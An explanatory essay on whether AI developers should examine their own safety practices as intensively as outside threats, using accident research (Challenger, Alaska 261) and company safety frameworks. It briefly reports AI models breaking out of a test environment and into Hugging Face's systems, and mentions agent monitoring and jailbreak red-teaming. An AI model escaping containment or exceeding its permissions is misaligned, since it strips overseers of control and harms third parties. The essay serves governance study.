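# Should AI companies examine their own practices as closely as outside threats?

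## What looking inward and looking outward mean at an AI company

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They look for dangers before and after they release a model, mostly in the models themselves and in how people might misuse them. For example, they check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether criminals are using it to write malware. A company can also examine its own conduct. Its managers may have cut a test short to meet a launch date, or an engineer may have raised a problem that never reached anyone with authority. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that work on AI risk has concentrated on what the systems can do and paid far less attention to whether the organisations building them tend to drift toward failure. The dispute is over how far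 companies should correct that imbalance.

Outward scanning is a developer's search for danger in what its models can do and in what outsiders might do with them. Inward scanning is a developer's search for danger in its own decisions, habits, incentives and handling of warnings. Testing a model counts as outward scanning even when the model sits on the company's own servers, because the developer is looking for danger in the product or its users rather than in the company.

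### Looking outward

Outward scanning usually follows a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Such frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It sets another at the point where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every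 three to six months that assesses the danger from its models and the strength of its safeguards.

Capability tests measure how close a model is to a threshold. Testers give it hard tasks and try to get its best performance, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Other staff try to break the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and some companies pay outsiders bounties for finding them. Threat-intelligence teams track malicious users and the methods they share.

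The last part of outward scanning is forecasting. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter applies only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", which its drafters assumed would be between five and fifteen companies.

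An AI company can set specific targets for finding outside threats. In one of its policies, Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until its own staff find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. The governance commitments in the same policy include no comparable target for finding the company's own lapses, and it is not obvious what such a target would be.

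### Looking inward

Inward scanning builds on an older idea, safety culture, which means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger in daily work. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The IET, a British engineering institution, quotes a broader definition from the UK's Health and Safety Commission that refers to values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour and could apply to any workplace.

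The nuclear group saw a problem with its concept of safety culture, because managers at any organisation will say, when asked, that they already do everything it requires. The group answered that attitudes are invisible but produce visible signs, and that anyone assessing an organisation should judge it by those signs. The parts of inward scanning are mostly ways of collecting this evidence.

Staff surveys are the most direct way for a company to look inward. The European Commission's chapter lists, among the signs of a healthy "risk culture", anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's framework. Researchers call employees' survey answers about how seriously their organisation takes safety its "safety climate", and use this as a measure of safety culture. But the choice of questions matters more than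 the use of a survey. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' written policies, gave Elon Musk's company xAI 50% for risk culture, citing its statement that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Employees would be looking outward in such a survey, and management could receive thoughtful forecasts without learning whether anyone is afraid to speak up. xAI still did well by comparison, since eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on the same item.

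Surveys show the general mood, but to learn of a particular breach a company needs noncompliance reports, in which employees, often anonymously, report that the company is breaking its own safety framework. Anthropic describes an anonymous channel for such reports, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, and an open forum for suggesting safety improvements. Having these channels doesn't guarantee good escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it.

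An internal audit unit checks whether the company's risk controls work, without waiting for a complaint, and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. By 1991, the IAEA's advisers expected large organisations in the nuclear industry to have similar independent internal units that scrutinised safety practices at the plant and reported to senior management.

Companies can also learn from near misses, which the Commission's chapter defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the chapter, reports of serious incidents should include data on near misses so that patterns become visible. A near miss calls for looking both outward, at what the model did, and inward, at why the company's procedures let it get so close to a serious incident and whether only luck prevented one.

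Finally, a company can check whether it kept its commitments. Anthropic did this in October 2024, a year after adopting its framework, and published the lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had changed the tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it answer several times and taking the best answer. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in its new policy it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but the same organisation found the lapses, judged how much they mattered and rewrote the rule, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the change was sensible or just convenient. The weak testing techniques are also a more serious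 lapse than the three-day delay, because they undermine the outward scan by making the model look less capable than it is.

### Hazards, leaks and the company's own agents

Companies also watch their staff to prevent theft. In the same October 2024 announcement, Anthropic described planned protections that included several levels of clearance, compartments limiting what each employee can reach, monitoring of access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an insider-threat programme, and decoys such as fake weights to catch intruders. This kind of internal security covers people inside the company, but it differs from inward scanning because its purpose is to catch someone who might carry something out, not to find what the company is getting wrong.

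Internal security can discourage employees from examining their company's own practices. Someone who suspects a faulty test will often have to read data beyond her own task, keep copies and talk to people on other teams, and leak investigators look for similar behaviour. Dividing work into compartments also means fewer people see enough of it to notice a problem. This is an argument from incentives, not a measured effect. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a thief who holds the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report noncompliance from retaliation, which should help, but the promise may not cover the investigating they did beforehand.

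Developers also run AI agents on their own systems. These models write code, launch experiments and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Monitoring them is partly outward scanning, because it examines what a model does. It also involves looking inward, because the agent works with permissions that employees gave it, on systems that employees built, and an employee receives any alert about it. The Commission's chapter counts AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled staff and industrial spies.

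Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state would similarly use one set of logs for internal security and both kinds of scanning. The company intends to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (human or AI), and training that departs from its published principles for its models.

Monitoring an AI agent can answer outward questions, such as what the agent did and what it could do next, and inward ones, such as who gave it access, who saw the alert and whether that person passed it on. A company can do well on one set and poorly on the other. An OpenAI team saw agents misbehaving in late May 2026, but, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July.

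### One warning on its way to a release

In a hypothetical case, an engineer is checking the biology tests for a model her company plans to release in eight days. The safety framework calls for ten attempts at each question, with the best answer counted, but the test script allowed only one. The model scored just under the threshold and might have exceeded it with ten attempts.

She tells her team leader, who is not alarmed because the last two models went out with the same script and nothing happened. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, in which breaking a safety norm gradually comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. He makes a note to fix the script next quarter. She files a noncompliance report and attaches logs from another team's folder, which sets off an alert in the security department. The report reaches the officer responsible for the framework.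 A rerun would take four days and most of the computing power the company has reserved for the launch. The officer goes to the chief executive, who can delay the release or approve it.

The company needed someone to check how it tested, and a way for that person's findings to reach the release decision without stopping at the team leader's note. More outward scanning with the same script would not have helped, because running the test every night would have produced the same reassuring score.

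### What "as intensively" can mean

People who argue about whether a company should examine itself "as intensively" as it examines outside threats may be measuring different things. Four measures cover most of the possibilities: the resources spent, how often the examinations happen, how independent the examiners are, and how much power they have to stop work.

The Commission's chapter lists staff, funds, access to information and computing power as resources, and the officer in the invented case lacks computing power. Equal budgets would be a poor target, because testing a leading model takes a great deal of computing and a staff survey takes almost none. It would be fairer to compare whether each kind of search has enough resources to be done properly. The IAEA's advisers describe this in terms of experienced staff who can work "without undue haste or pressure".

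Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on noncompliance reports and plans to commission an outside check of its main procedures about once a year. That check is less frequent than the risk reports, which come every three to six months, but the difference need not be a sign of neglect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. A yearly review would find a faulty script from eight days before a launch long after the model had been released.

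An examiner's independence depends on who pays them, who promotes them and who can overrule them. The Commission's chapter sets a strict standard for outsiders, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. Insiders can have a weaker form of independence, for instance when the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator given access inside a company to examine its models and practices, falls between the two.

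Anthropic's arrangement shows how hard it is for insiders to examine their own company well. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions and also receives reports that the company has broken its policy, so a complaint about a release could go to the person who approved it. The company therefore offers other recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer and, for complaints about the officer's own conduct, a board member.

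The other three measures achieve very little without the power to stop work. The IAEA's advisers wanted operators to state plainly that safety overrides production schedules when necessary. Barkett and colleagues want the authority to halt a release kept separate from the authority to ship it. They also want safety objections recorded, answered in writing and escalated outside the chain of managers under pressure to launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a risk report and any deployment that follows from it, then inform the board. The board must approve the report itself when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

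Companies do sometimes stop training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI halted some of its training after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. But the engineer in the invented case needs someone who can hold a release because of a doubt, before any breach has happened, and a company racing its competitors has much less reason to grant that power.

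There are roughly three views on how to balance inward and outward scrutiny. The first is that both deserve equal effort, because an organisation with bad habits will misread even good tests. The second puts outward scrutiny first, because any catastrophe would depend on something a model can do, so scarce safety staff should watch the models. Brundage and colleagues hold the third view, that outsiders should do much of the inward scrutiny because the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They intend audits to complement a company's internal safety work, not replace it.

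## Theories of how organisations drift and where scrutiny pays

Researchers who study industrial accidents have long disagreed about how far an organisation's habits can undermine its safety checks. Much of the debate goes back to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986.

### The Challenger launch

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of Challenger's rocket boosters. Before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they advised against flying below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven crew members died.

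The accepted explanation was that managers had knowingly taken a risk. In this account, NASA needed more flights to earn more from commercial satellites, so its managers ignored the engineers and broke the rules on passing safety concerns upward. Sociologists call this kind of decision-maker an "amoral calculator", someone who breaks a rule when the gain outweighs the likely penalty.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find amoral calculators too, but the archives changed her mind, as she explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). She used more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 onward. She found that the actions a presidential commission had called rule violations had followed NASA's rules, and concluded that the disaster came from a mistake, not misconduct.

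Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch starts nearly ten years earlier. Engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters, but some came back damaged. Each time, the group responsible for them first treated the damage as a heightened risk. It then looked for a cause, fixed it and reclassified the risk as acceptable. Most flights returned with no damage, so each case looked like a separate local fault. The group also expected problems, because the design was new and the boosters had to be reused. Each acceptance became the baseline for judging the next case. Vaughan thinks the group would have taken the damage as a clear warning if it had appeared all at once.

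Pressure helped keep the belief in place. The engineers had doubts, but answering them would have meant halting flights for a long time to run more tests, and the agency had promised Congress a cheap, busy shuttle. They also followed every procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were right. People elsewhere in NASA could not easily correct them because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, the way hierarchy and specialisation keep one part of an organisation from knowing what another is doing. NASA had a review process meant to overcome this, in which people from outside each group attacked its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers could only challenge what the group showed them.

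On the eve of the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold weather by telephone. Thiokol's engineers, rushing to meet a deadline they had set themselves, faxed their charts without checking them together. NASA managers found errors in the charts and criticised them harshly. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer, and their managers overruled the engineers. When they returned, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there had been expecting a cancellation. The one person who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call, following NASA's norms about who could speak.

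After the Challenger accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against booster damage for every earlier launch. The booster group had the same data but had never plotted it this way. The chart showed a clear link between cold and damage.

Amoral calculators and sincere but mistaken engineers call for different kinds of internal scrutiny. If managers are calculating, the company should look for concealment and punish it. Vaughan accepts that people should answer for harm, but she argues that punishment alone leaves the next person in the job under the same pressures. Her findings are a bigger problem for compliance checks, because an auditor who asked whether the booster group had followed NASA's rules would have passed it. An AI company's internal audit could likewise confirm that staff followed the safety framework while everyone's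 idea of an acceptable result slipped. To detect this, someone has to compare current practice with what the standard originally required and ask why each difference exists.

Challenger is a single case, though an unusually well-documented one. Vaughan also cites a study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. She doesn't deny that some managers do this. In a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment, the executives knew they were breaking the law but regarded it as normal in their industry. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and Vaughan sat on the board that investigated. A woman at a NASA lunch later told her in tears that she couldn't believe "we did this again."

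### How warnings get lost

The British sociologist Barry Turner described much of this pattern eight years before Challenger. According to the retrospective *Barry Turner*, he studied public inquiries into disasters and found that most of the trouble came early, in what he called an incubation period, when events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about danger pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Eventually some trigger sets off the disaster. People miss the signs because they hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, lose information in complicated situations, or are reluctant to fear the worst.

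Turner also wrote of "decoy" problems, which hold people's attention while a larger one grows. Outside threats could become a decoy at an AI company. Staff who spend their days fighting hackers and jailbreakers will rightly feel vigilant, but they can't infer from this that their own tests still work.

An organisation can also find its own faults and then explain them away. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, list warnings that preceded several famous accidents. Before the gas disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, an internal examination found 50 defects, all labelled "minor". There had already been a leak and a journalist's warning, and the plant had lost money three years in a row. More inspection would have lengthened a list that managers already discounted. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, distinguishes warnings that fail because people filter them out from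 those that people do not recognise and those they do not act on.

*Why we need new accident models*, by the aviation safety researcher Sidney Dekker, gives a precise example of gradual change. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out for lack of grease. The manufacturer had first recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It grew to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994, and in 1996 it became eight months, which for Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 hours. Over roughly the same years, the interval between checks for wear grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Each extension was small compared with the interval before it, no one broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks.

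Dekker calls this drift into failure and blames lopsided feedback. An airline that greases a part less often can see at once how much money it saves, but not how much safety it has given up, because the plane still lands. Each safe landing then seems to justify the longer interval. Likewise, an AI company that shortens a test releases its model a week earlier, and when nothing terrible happens, the decision looks like good judgement.

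Drift also changes what people think is worth reporting. Mechanics greased the mechanism at night, sometimes in the rain, through openings that barely fitted one hand. None of them reported these conditions, because they considered them a normal part of the job. Dekker argues that they would not have done so even at an airline where everyone felt safe reporting. This is a serious problem for companies that rely on noncompliance reports, because a hotline can protect employees who see a violation, but they won't use it to report something they consider normal.

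### Whether scrutiny can prevent accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better habits could solve the problem. His theory of normal accidents began with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that in some systems, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee ("interactive complexity") and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to stop it ("tight coupling"). He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they will happen eventually, however careful people are. Extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity.

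Perrow did not take this argument so far as to make inward scanning nearly pointless. *Barry Turner* quotes him saying that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and that only a substantial minority came from small failures interacting unexpectedly.

His own starting case, Three Mile Island, looks fairly preventable. Derivan, who wrote *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014), was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open in an event that began almost exactly like that accident. A senior engineer at the company that supplied both reactors later warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the industry failed to pass the warning on. Thirteen months after the warning, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission found that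 poor training had left the operators unprepared and that their mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the 1988 failure of an Aloha Airlines fuselage to argue that some technological failures, which he calls epistemic accidents, involve no error that anyone could have foreseen. AI companies probably face more of these than airlines do, since researchers understand large models far less than engineers understand aircraft. Neither examining their own practices nor watching for outside threats will catch a danger that nobody yet knows how to look for.

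Researchers at Berkeley answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, spent time aboard American aircraft carriers, where almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. They credited the carriers' safety record to constant training and a habit of questioning routine procedures. They also found that even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so when he saw danger. Superiors might criticise his judgement later, but they would not punish him for being wrong and often praised him publicly if he was right.

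Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow classified whole industries, although engineers can make the same kind of system loosely or tightly coupled, and some industries he ranked as dangerous have excellent safety records. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations because they were safe, which does not prove that the practices they saw there were the cause. The aircraft carriers they studied were also operating in peacetime, with technology that had changed slowly, and could cancel flights in bad weather without much loss. Such conditions are rare for companies in competitive markets, especially AI companies.

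The junior sailor's power also works partly because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, he can use it only in the safe direction, by calling off a landing. He doesn't need to understand the whole ship to do that. Delaying the release of an AI model is a similar decision, and a safer one than most, because a model that stays on the company's servers for another week can't hurt its customers, and the cost of the delay is commercial. Stopping an AI agent that is already running a customer's systems is different, because an abrupt halt could also cause harm.

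### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues described their September 2026 paper as the first sustained attempt to apply this research to leading AI companies. They identify four mechanisms behind normalised deviance. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that a launch is dangerous. False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from people who could act on them. Independent oversight erodes as regulators grow closer to the companies they regulate.

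The Challenger disaster has been used to show production pressure and false assurance, and Three Mile Island to show structural secrecy. On that reading, operators at Three Mile Island had spent years working around small faults without reporting them, until the official procedures no longer described how they ran the plant.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a case of weak oversight. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software, called MCAS, to offset their effect on the plane's handling. Over time Boeing gave the software more control over the plane and let it depend on a single sensor. Faulty readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on two airliners, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised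 concerns.

The 737 MAX fits the theory less well than Challenger does. By the paper's own account, Boeing modified an old plane partly to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and commercial pressure overrode risks that its engineers knew about. That is closer to the amoral calculator than to Vaughan's sincere engineers. An AI company could have both problems, with executives who deliberately trade safety for commercial gain and staff who gradually stop seeing it as a trade.

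Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI companies. The pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, both the model and the tests look sound. Safety researchers work apart from product teams, and several have resigned publicly, saying that products came first. The companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks, and they employ most of the people with the expertise to check them. They also lack the decades of operating experience that NASA and Boeing had.

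The claim about self-regulation is the best supported of these, because anyone can read the frameworks and see who makes the decisions. The paper also argues that people urging caution at AI companies now bear the burden of proof, just as engineers did at NASA. The support for this claim is weaker, because three of the four works cited for it were published in 2018 or earlier. Those works help explain why a race would put the burden on people urging caution, but they are too old to be evidence of how companies decide on releases today.

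All three cases are also disasters, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Perrow likewise complained that accident inquiries never examine similar organisations that did not fail. Lists of ignored warnings can be very persuasive. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* notes, for example, that tyres had burst and pierced the fuel tanks on five flights before the Concorde crash of 2000. But nobody compiles the warnings ignored at organisations where nothing went wrong.

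### Telling drift from learning

The paper acknowledges that its evidence of resignations, rewritten policies and gaps between test results and real behaviour is consistent with drift, but also with organisations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions." For example, a company that relaxes a rule may have found that the rule was useless.

One proposed way to tell whether an AI company is learning or coming to accept deviance as normal is to study the successive versions of its safety framework. Researchers would code every revision as stricter or looser and compare it with a timeline of events. If the company is learning, changes should follow new safety information, such as a test result or an incident. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and the language should grow more permissive over time.

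This is a good idea, but it would be hard to carry out. A rival's launch is a competitive event, but it also provides safety information by showing what such a model can do and how people misuse it. There are only a few leading companies with a few revisions each, so one or two ambiguous cases could decide the result. The most useful evidence would come from events that are purely competitive, such as a rival's new funding, or purely about safety, such as an accident in a laboratory that has no competitors.

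The test would also miss drift that never reaches a document. It would have caught the drift at Alaska Airlines, which wrote each longer interval into its maintenance schedule. But the hypothetical engineer's faulty biology script breaks the framework without anyone rewriting it, so someone has to look at the script to find the fault.

### Where extra effort does the most good

None of these theories gives a reason to spend the same amount on inward and outward scanning. A better guide is to follow a danger through the company. Someone has to notice it, the warning has to reach a person with authority, and that person has to act. If any step fails, the harm goes ahead. Harm averted therefore depends on a product:

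Harm averted = (harm at stake) × P(detect) × P(escalate) × P(act)

P(detect) is the chance that someone in the company recognises the danger. P(escalate) is the chance that a recognised danger reaches a person who can stop it, and P(act) is the chance that this person stops it. Looking for outside threats mostly raises P(detect). Examining the company's own practices mostly raises P(escalate) and P(act), though it can also raise P(detect) by finding a broken test.

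The figures below are illustrative, and no one has measured them at a real company. The last column gives the fraction of possible harm that the company prevents.

| Company | Detect | Escalate | Act | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, poor follow-through | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| Same company, better detection | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.248 |
| Same company, better escalation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.360 |
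| Poor tests, good follow-through | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.271 |
| Same company, better detection | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.451 |
| Same company, better escalation | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.282 |

A company that has good tests but fails to act on three quarters of the problems it finds gains little from making those tests near-perfect. It gains far more from getting warnings to the right person. If a company's tests are poor but its managers already respond to almost every warning they hear, it should improve the tests.

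The gain from improving one step is the size of the improvement multiplied by the rates of the other two steps. At the company with good tests, one more percentage point of detection adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.0025, while a point of escalation adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.0045. Detection is the better investment there only if a point of it costs less than about 56% as much as a point of escalation. At the company with poor tests, detection is worth buying even if a point of it costs three times as much as a point of escalation.

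A sensible company would keep moving money toward whichever step gives the most extra protection per dollar, until an extra dollar would add the same protection at every step. Economists call this equalising marginal returns. A company that already spends fifty times as much on testing as on its reporting system may still be right to put the next dollar into testing.

Giving junior staff the power to stop work, as the Navy does, removes the need for escalation. If the engineer who spots a problem can hold the release herself, and does so half the time, the company with good tests averts 45% of problems (0.9 × 0.5), twice as many as before. But the formula leaves out false alarms, so it would give a perfect score for action to a company that stopped for every doubt, even though that company might never release anything.

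### When drift weakens detection

The theories of drift give good reason to think that the steps, treated separately so far, affect one another. Suppose the staff at the company with good tests come to regard a third of real danger signs as normal. Even with the tests unchanged, detection falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and harm averted falls from 0.225 to 0.15. Improving the tests from 0.9 to 0.99 would then raise harm averted only to 0.165, a smaller gain than before, because staff would still dismiss a third of the signs the tests detect. Inward scrutiny that halved the share of dismissed signs would instead raise it to about 0.188.

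If the same habits also cut escalation and action by a third each, the company prevents only 6.7% of the possible harm, but its test reports would look the same. This is the best argument for scanning inward more than the simple formula suggests, because one improvement in how people judge danger could raise all three numbers. It also means that a company's own estimate of its weakest step is least reliable when drift is worst.

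Internal scrutiny can also cause harm. Vaughan describes how NASA engineers who had once worked closely with the hardware came to oversee contractors and were buried in procedure and paperwork. As the agency added layers of accountability, its engineers had less time for the technical work that might have found the fault. An AI company could likewise find fewer problems if it made its best testers spend their week documenting compliance.

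### Three objections

A graver threat makes a failure at any step more harmful, because the harm at stake multiplies every step in the formula. Many people would object that outside threats are graver than internal lapses, since a pathogen designed with a model's help could kill millions and a missed audit kills nobody. But if a possible attack would do 1,000 units of harm, the company with good tests averts 22.5 more units by improving detection to 0.99 and 135 more by improving escalation to 0.8.

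The objection is stronger against inward scanning unconnected to a grave threat. Checking how staff handle a biology test matters more than checking whether a policy document went out on time. The objection also holds where the company's response is automatic. A filter that blocks dangerous requests as soon as it recognises them needs no manager's approval, so the probabilities of escalation and action are already close to 1, and nearly all the benefit comes from better detection. For everyday misuse, then, it may well be right to put outward scanning first.

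A company can measure many of the effects of drift, which partly answers another objection, that culture is too vague to measure. The objection has some merit. Leveson and colleagues complain that both sides of the older debate left key terms poorly defined, and surveys of safety climate need statistical evidence that they predict anything. But at Alaska Airlines, anyone could have compared the greasing interval of 2,550 hours with the original 300. An AI company could count how often it postpones a required test, how long a warning takes to reach someone who can stop a release, and how many results it reclassifies from worrying to acceptable. It could also send a planted warning through the system to see where it stops.

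These numbers would show where to look without proving that anything is wrong. Airlines extend many maintenance intervals for sound reasons, and people can tell which extension mattered only in hindsight. Dekker also notes that technicians never had to record the wear they measured, so nobody could see it getting steadily worse. Keeping a record would have taken little effort and would have let someone question the trend.

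People can also game whatever a company measures. If managers earn bonuses for few noncompliance reports, employees will learn not to file them, and if the company rewards reporting, it will get plenty of trivial ones. Bhopal's 50 "minor" defects show how easily a label can make many defects look harmless. Vaughan favours frequent visits by regulators because outsiders notice what insiders take for granted, but she admits that some employees will respond by hiding things more carefully.

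Outward measures have the same weakness, since a company can keep a model's score under a capability threshold by testing it badly. Inward measures are probably easier to fake, because the managers being examined control most of the records. A company can make faking harder by not tying anyone's pay to the measures, and by letting someone who does not report to those managers choose the measures and change them without notice.

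## What company frameworks and laws require

AI companies have promised some of these internal checks in their safety frameworks, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have begun to require a few. Both the frameworks and the laws are far more specific about dangerous models than about a company's own failings. They also show only what a company should do, and a company that promises a yearly review may still do it badly or skip it.

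### Three frameworks side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the company's firm promises concern risk reports, including what they cover, who approves them and who may read them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and it needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans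 to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that OpenAI's top management can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has similar thresholds called critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to one, then draws up a response plan. Before a general release, the company's governance bodies must approve a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework has no procedure for staff to report breaches of it.

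| Duty | What the company looks for | How often | Who looks | What it publishes | What a bad finding requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outward** | | | | | |
| Anthropic, risk reports | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Every 3–6 months, plus updates for much stronger models | Its own experts, sometimes outside reviewers | A redacted report | An explanation of why the benefits justify the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations |
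| OpenAI, capability tests | High and Critical abilities | During development and before major releases | Its own staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Reports at each launch | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, early-warning tests | Critical capability levels | At intervals during a model's life | Its own staff and governance bodies | Summaries with model releases | A response plan, and an accepted safety argument before general release |
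| **Inward** | | | | | |
| Anthropic, noncompliance reports | Breaches of its framework | Whenever staff report one | The responsible officer or another recipient | Nothing compulsory | Correction; notice to the board if there is a material safety risk |
| Anthropic, procedural review | Whether it kept its main procedural promises | About once a year | An outside firm | Nothing compulsory | Nothing stated |
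| OpenAI, noncompliance reports | Breaches of its framework | Whenever staff report one | The company | Nothing compulsory | Proportionate correction |

The largest difference is in the last column. OpenAI has named in writing at least one finding about the world outside the company that should stop its work, and in August 2026 it had to decide how to interpret that promise.

### How a threshold slowed Astra

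On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. At that point, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

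OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

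OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The company had restarted the large training run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

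A written threshold helped slow OpenAI's most advanced work, at real commercial cost, based on a suspicion that later tests confirmed. But OpenAI has also linked the two-week pause to a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Forlini, it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have paused if Astra had reached the threshold but the incident had not happened.

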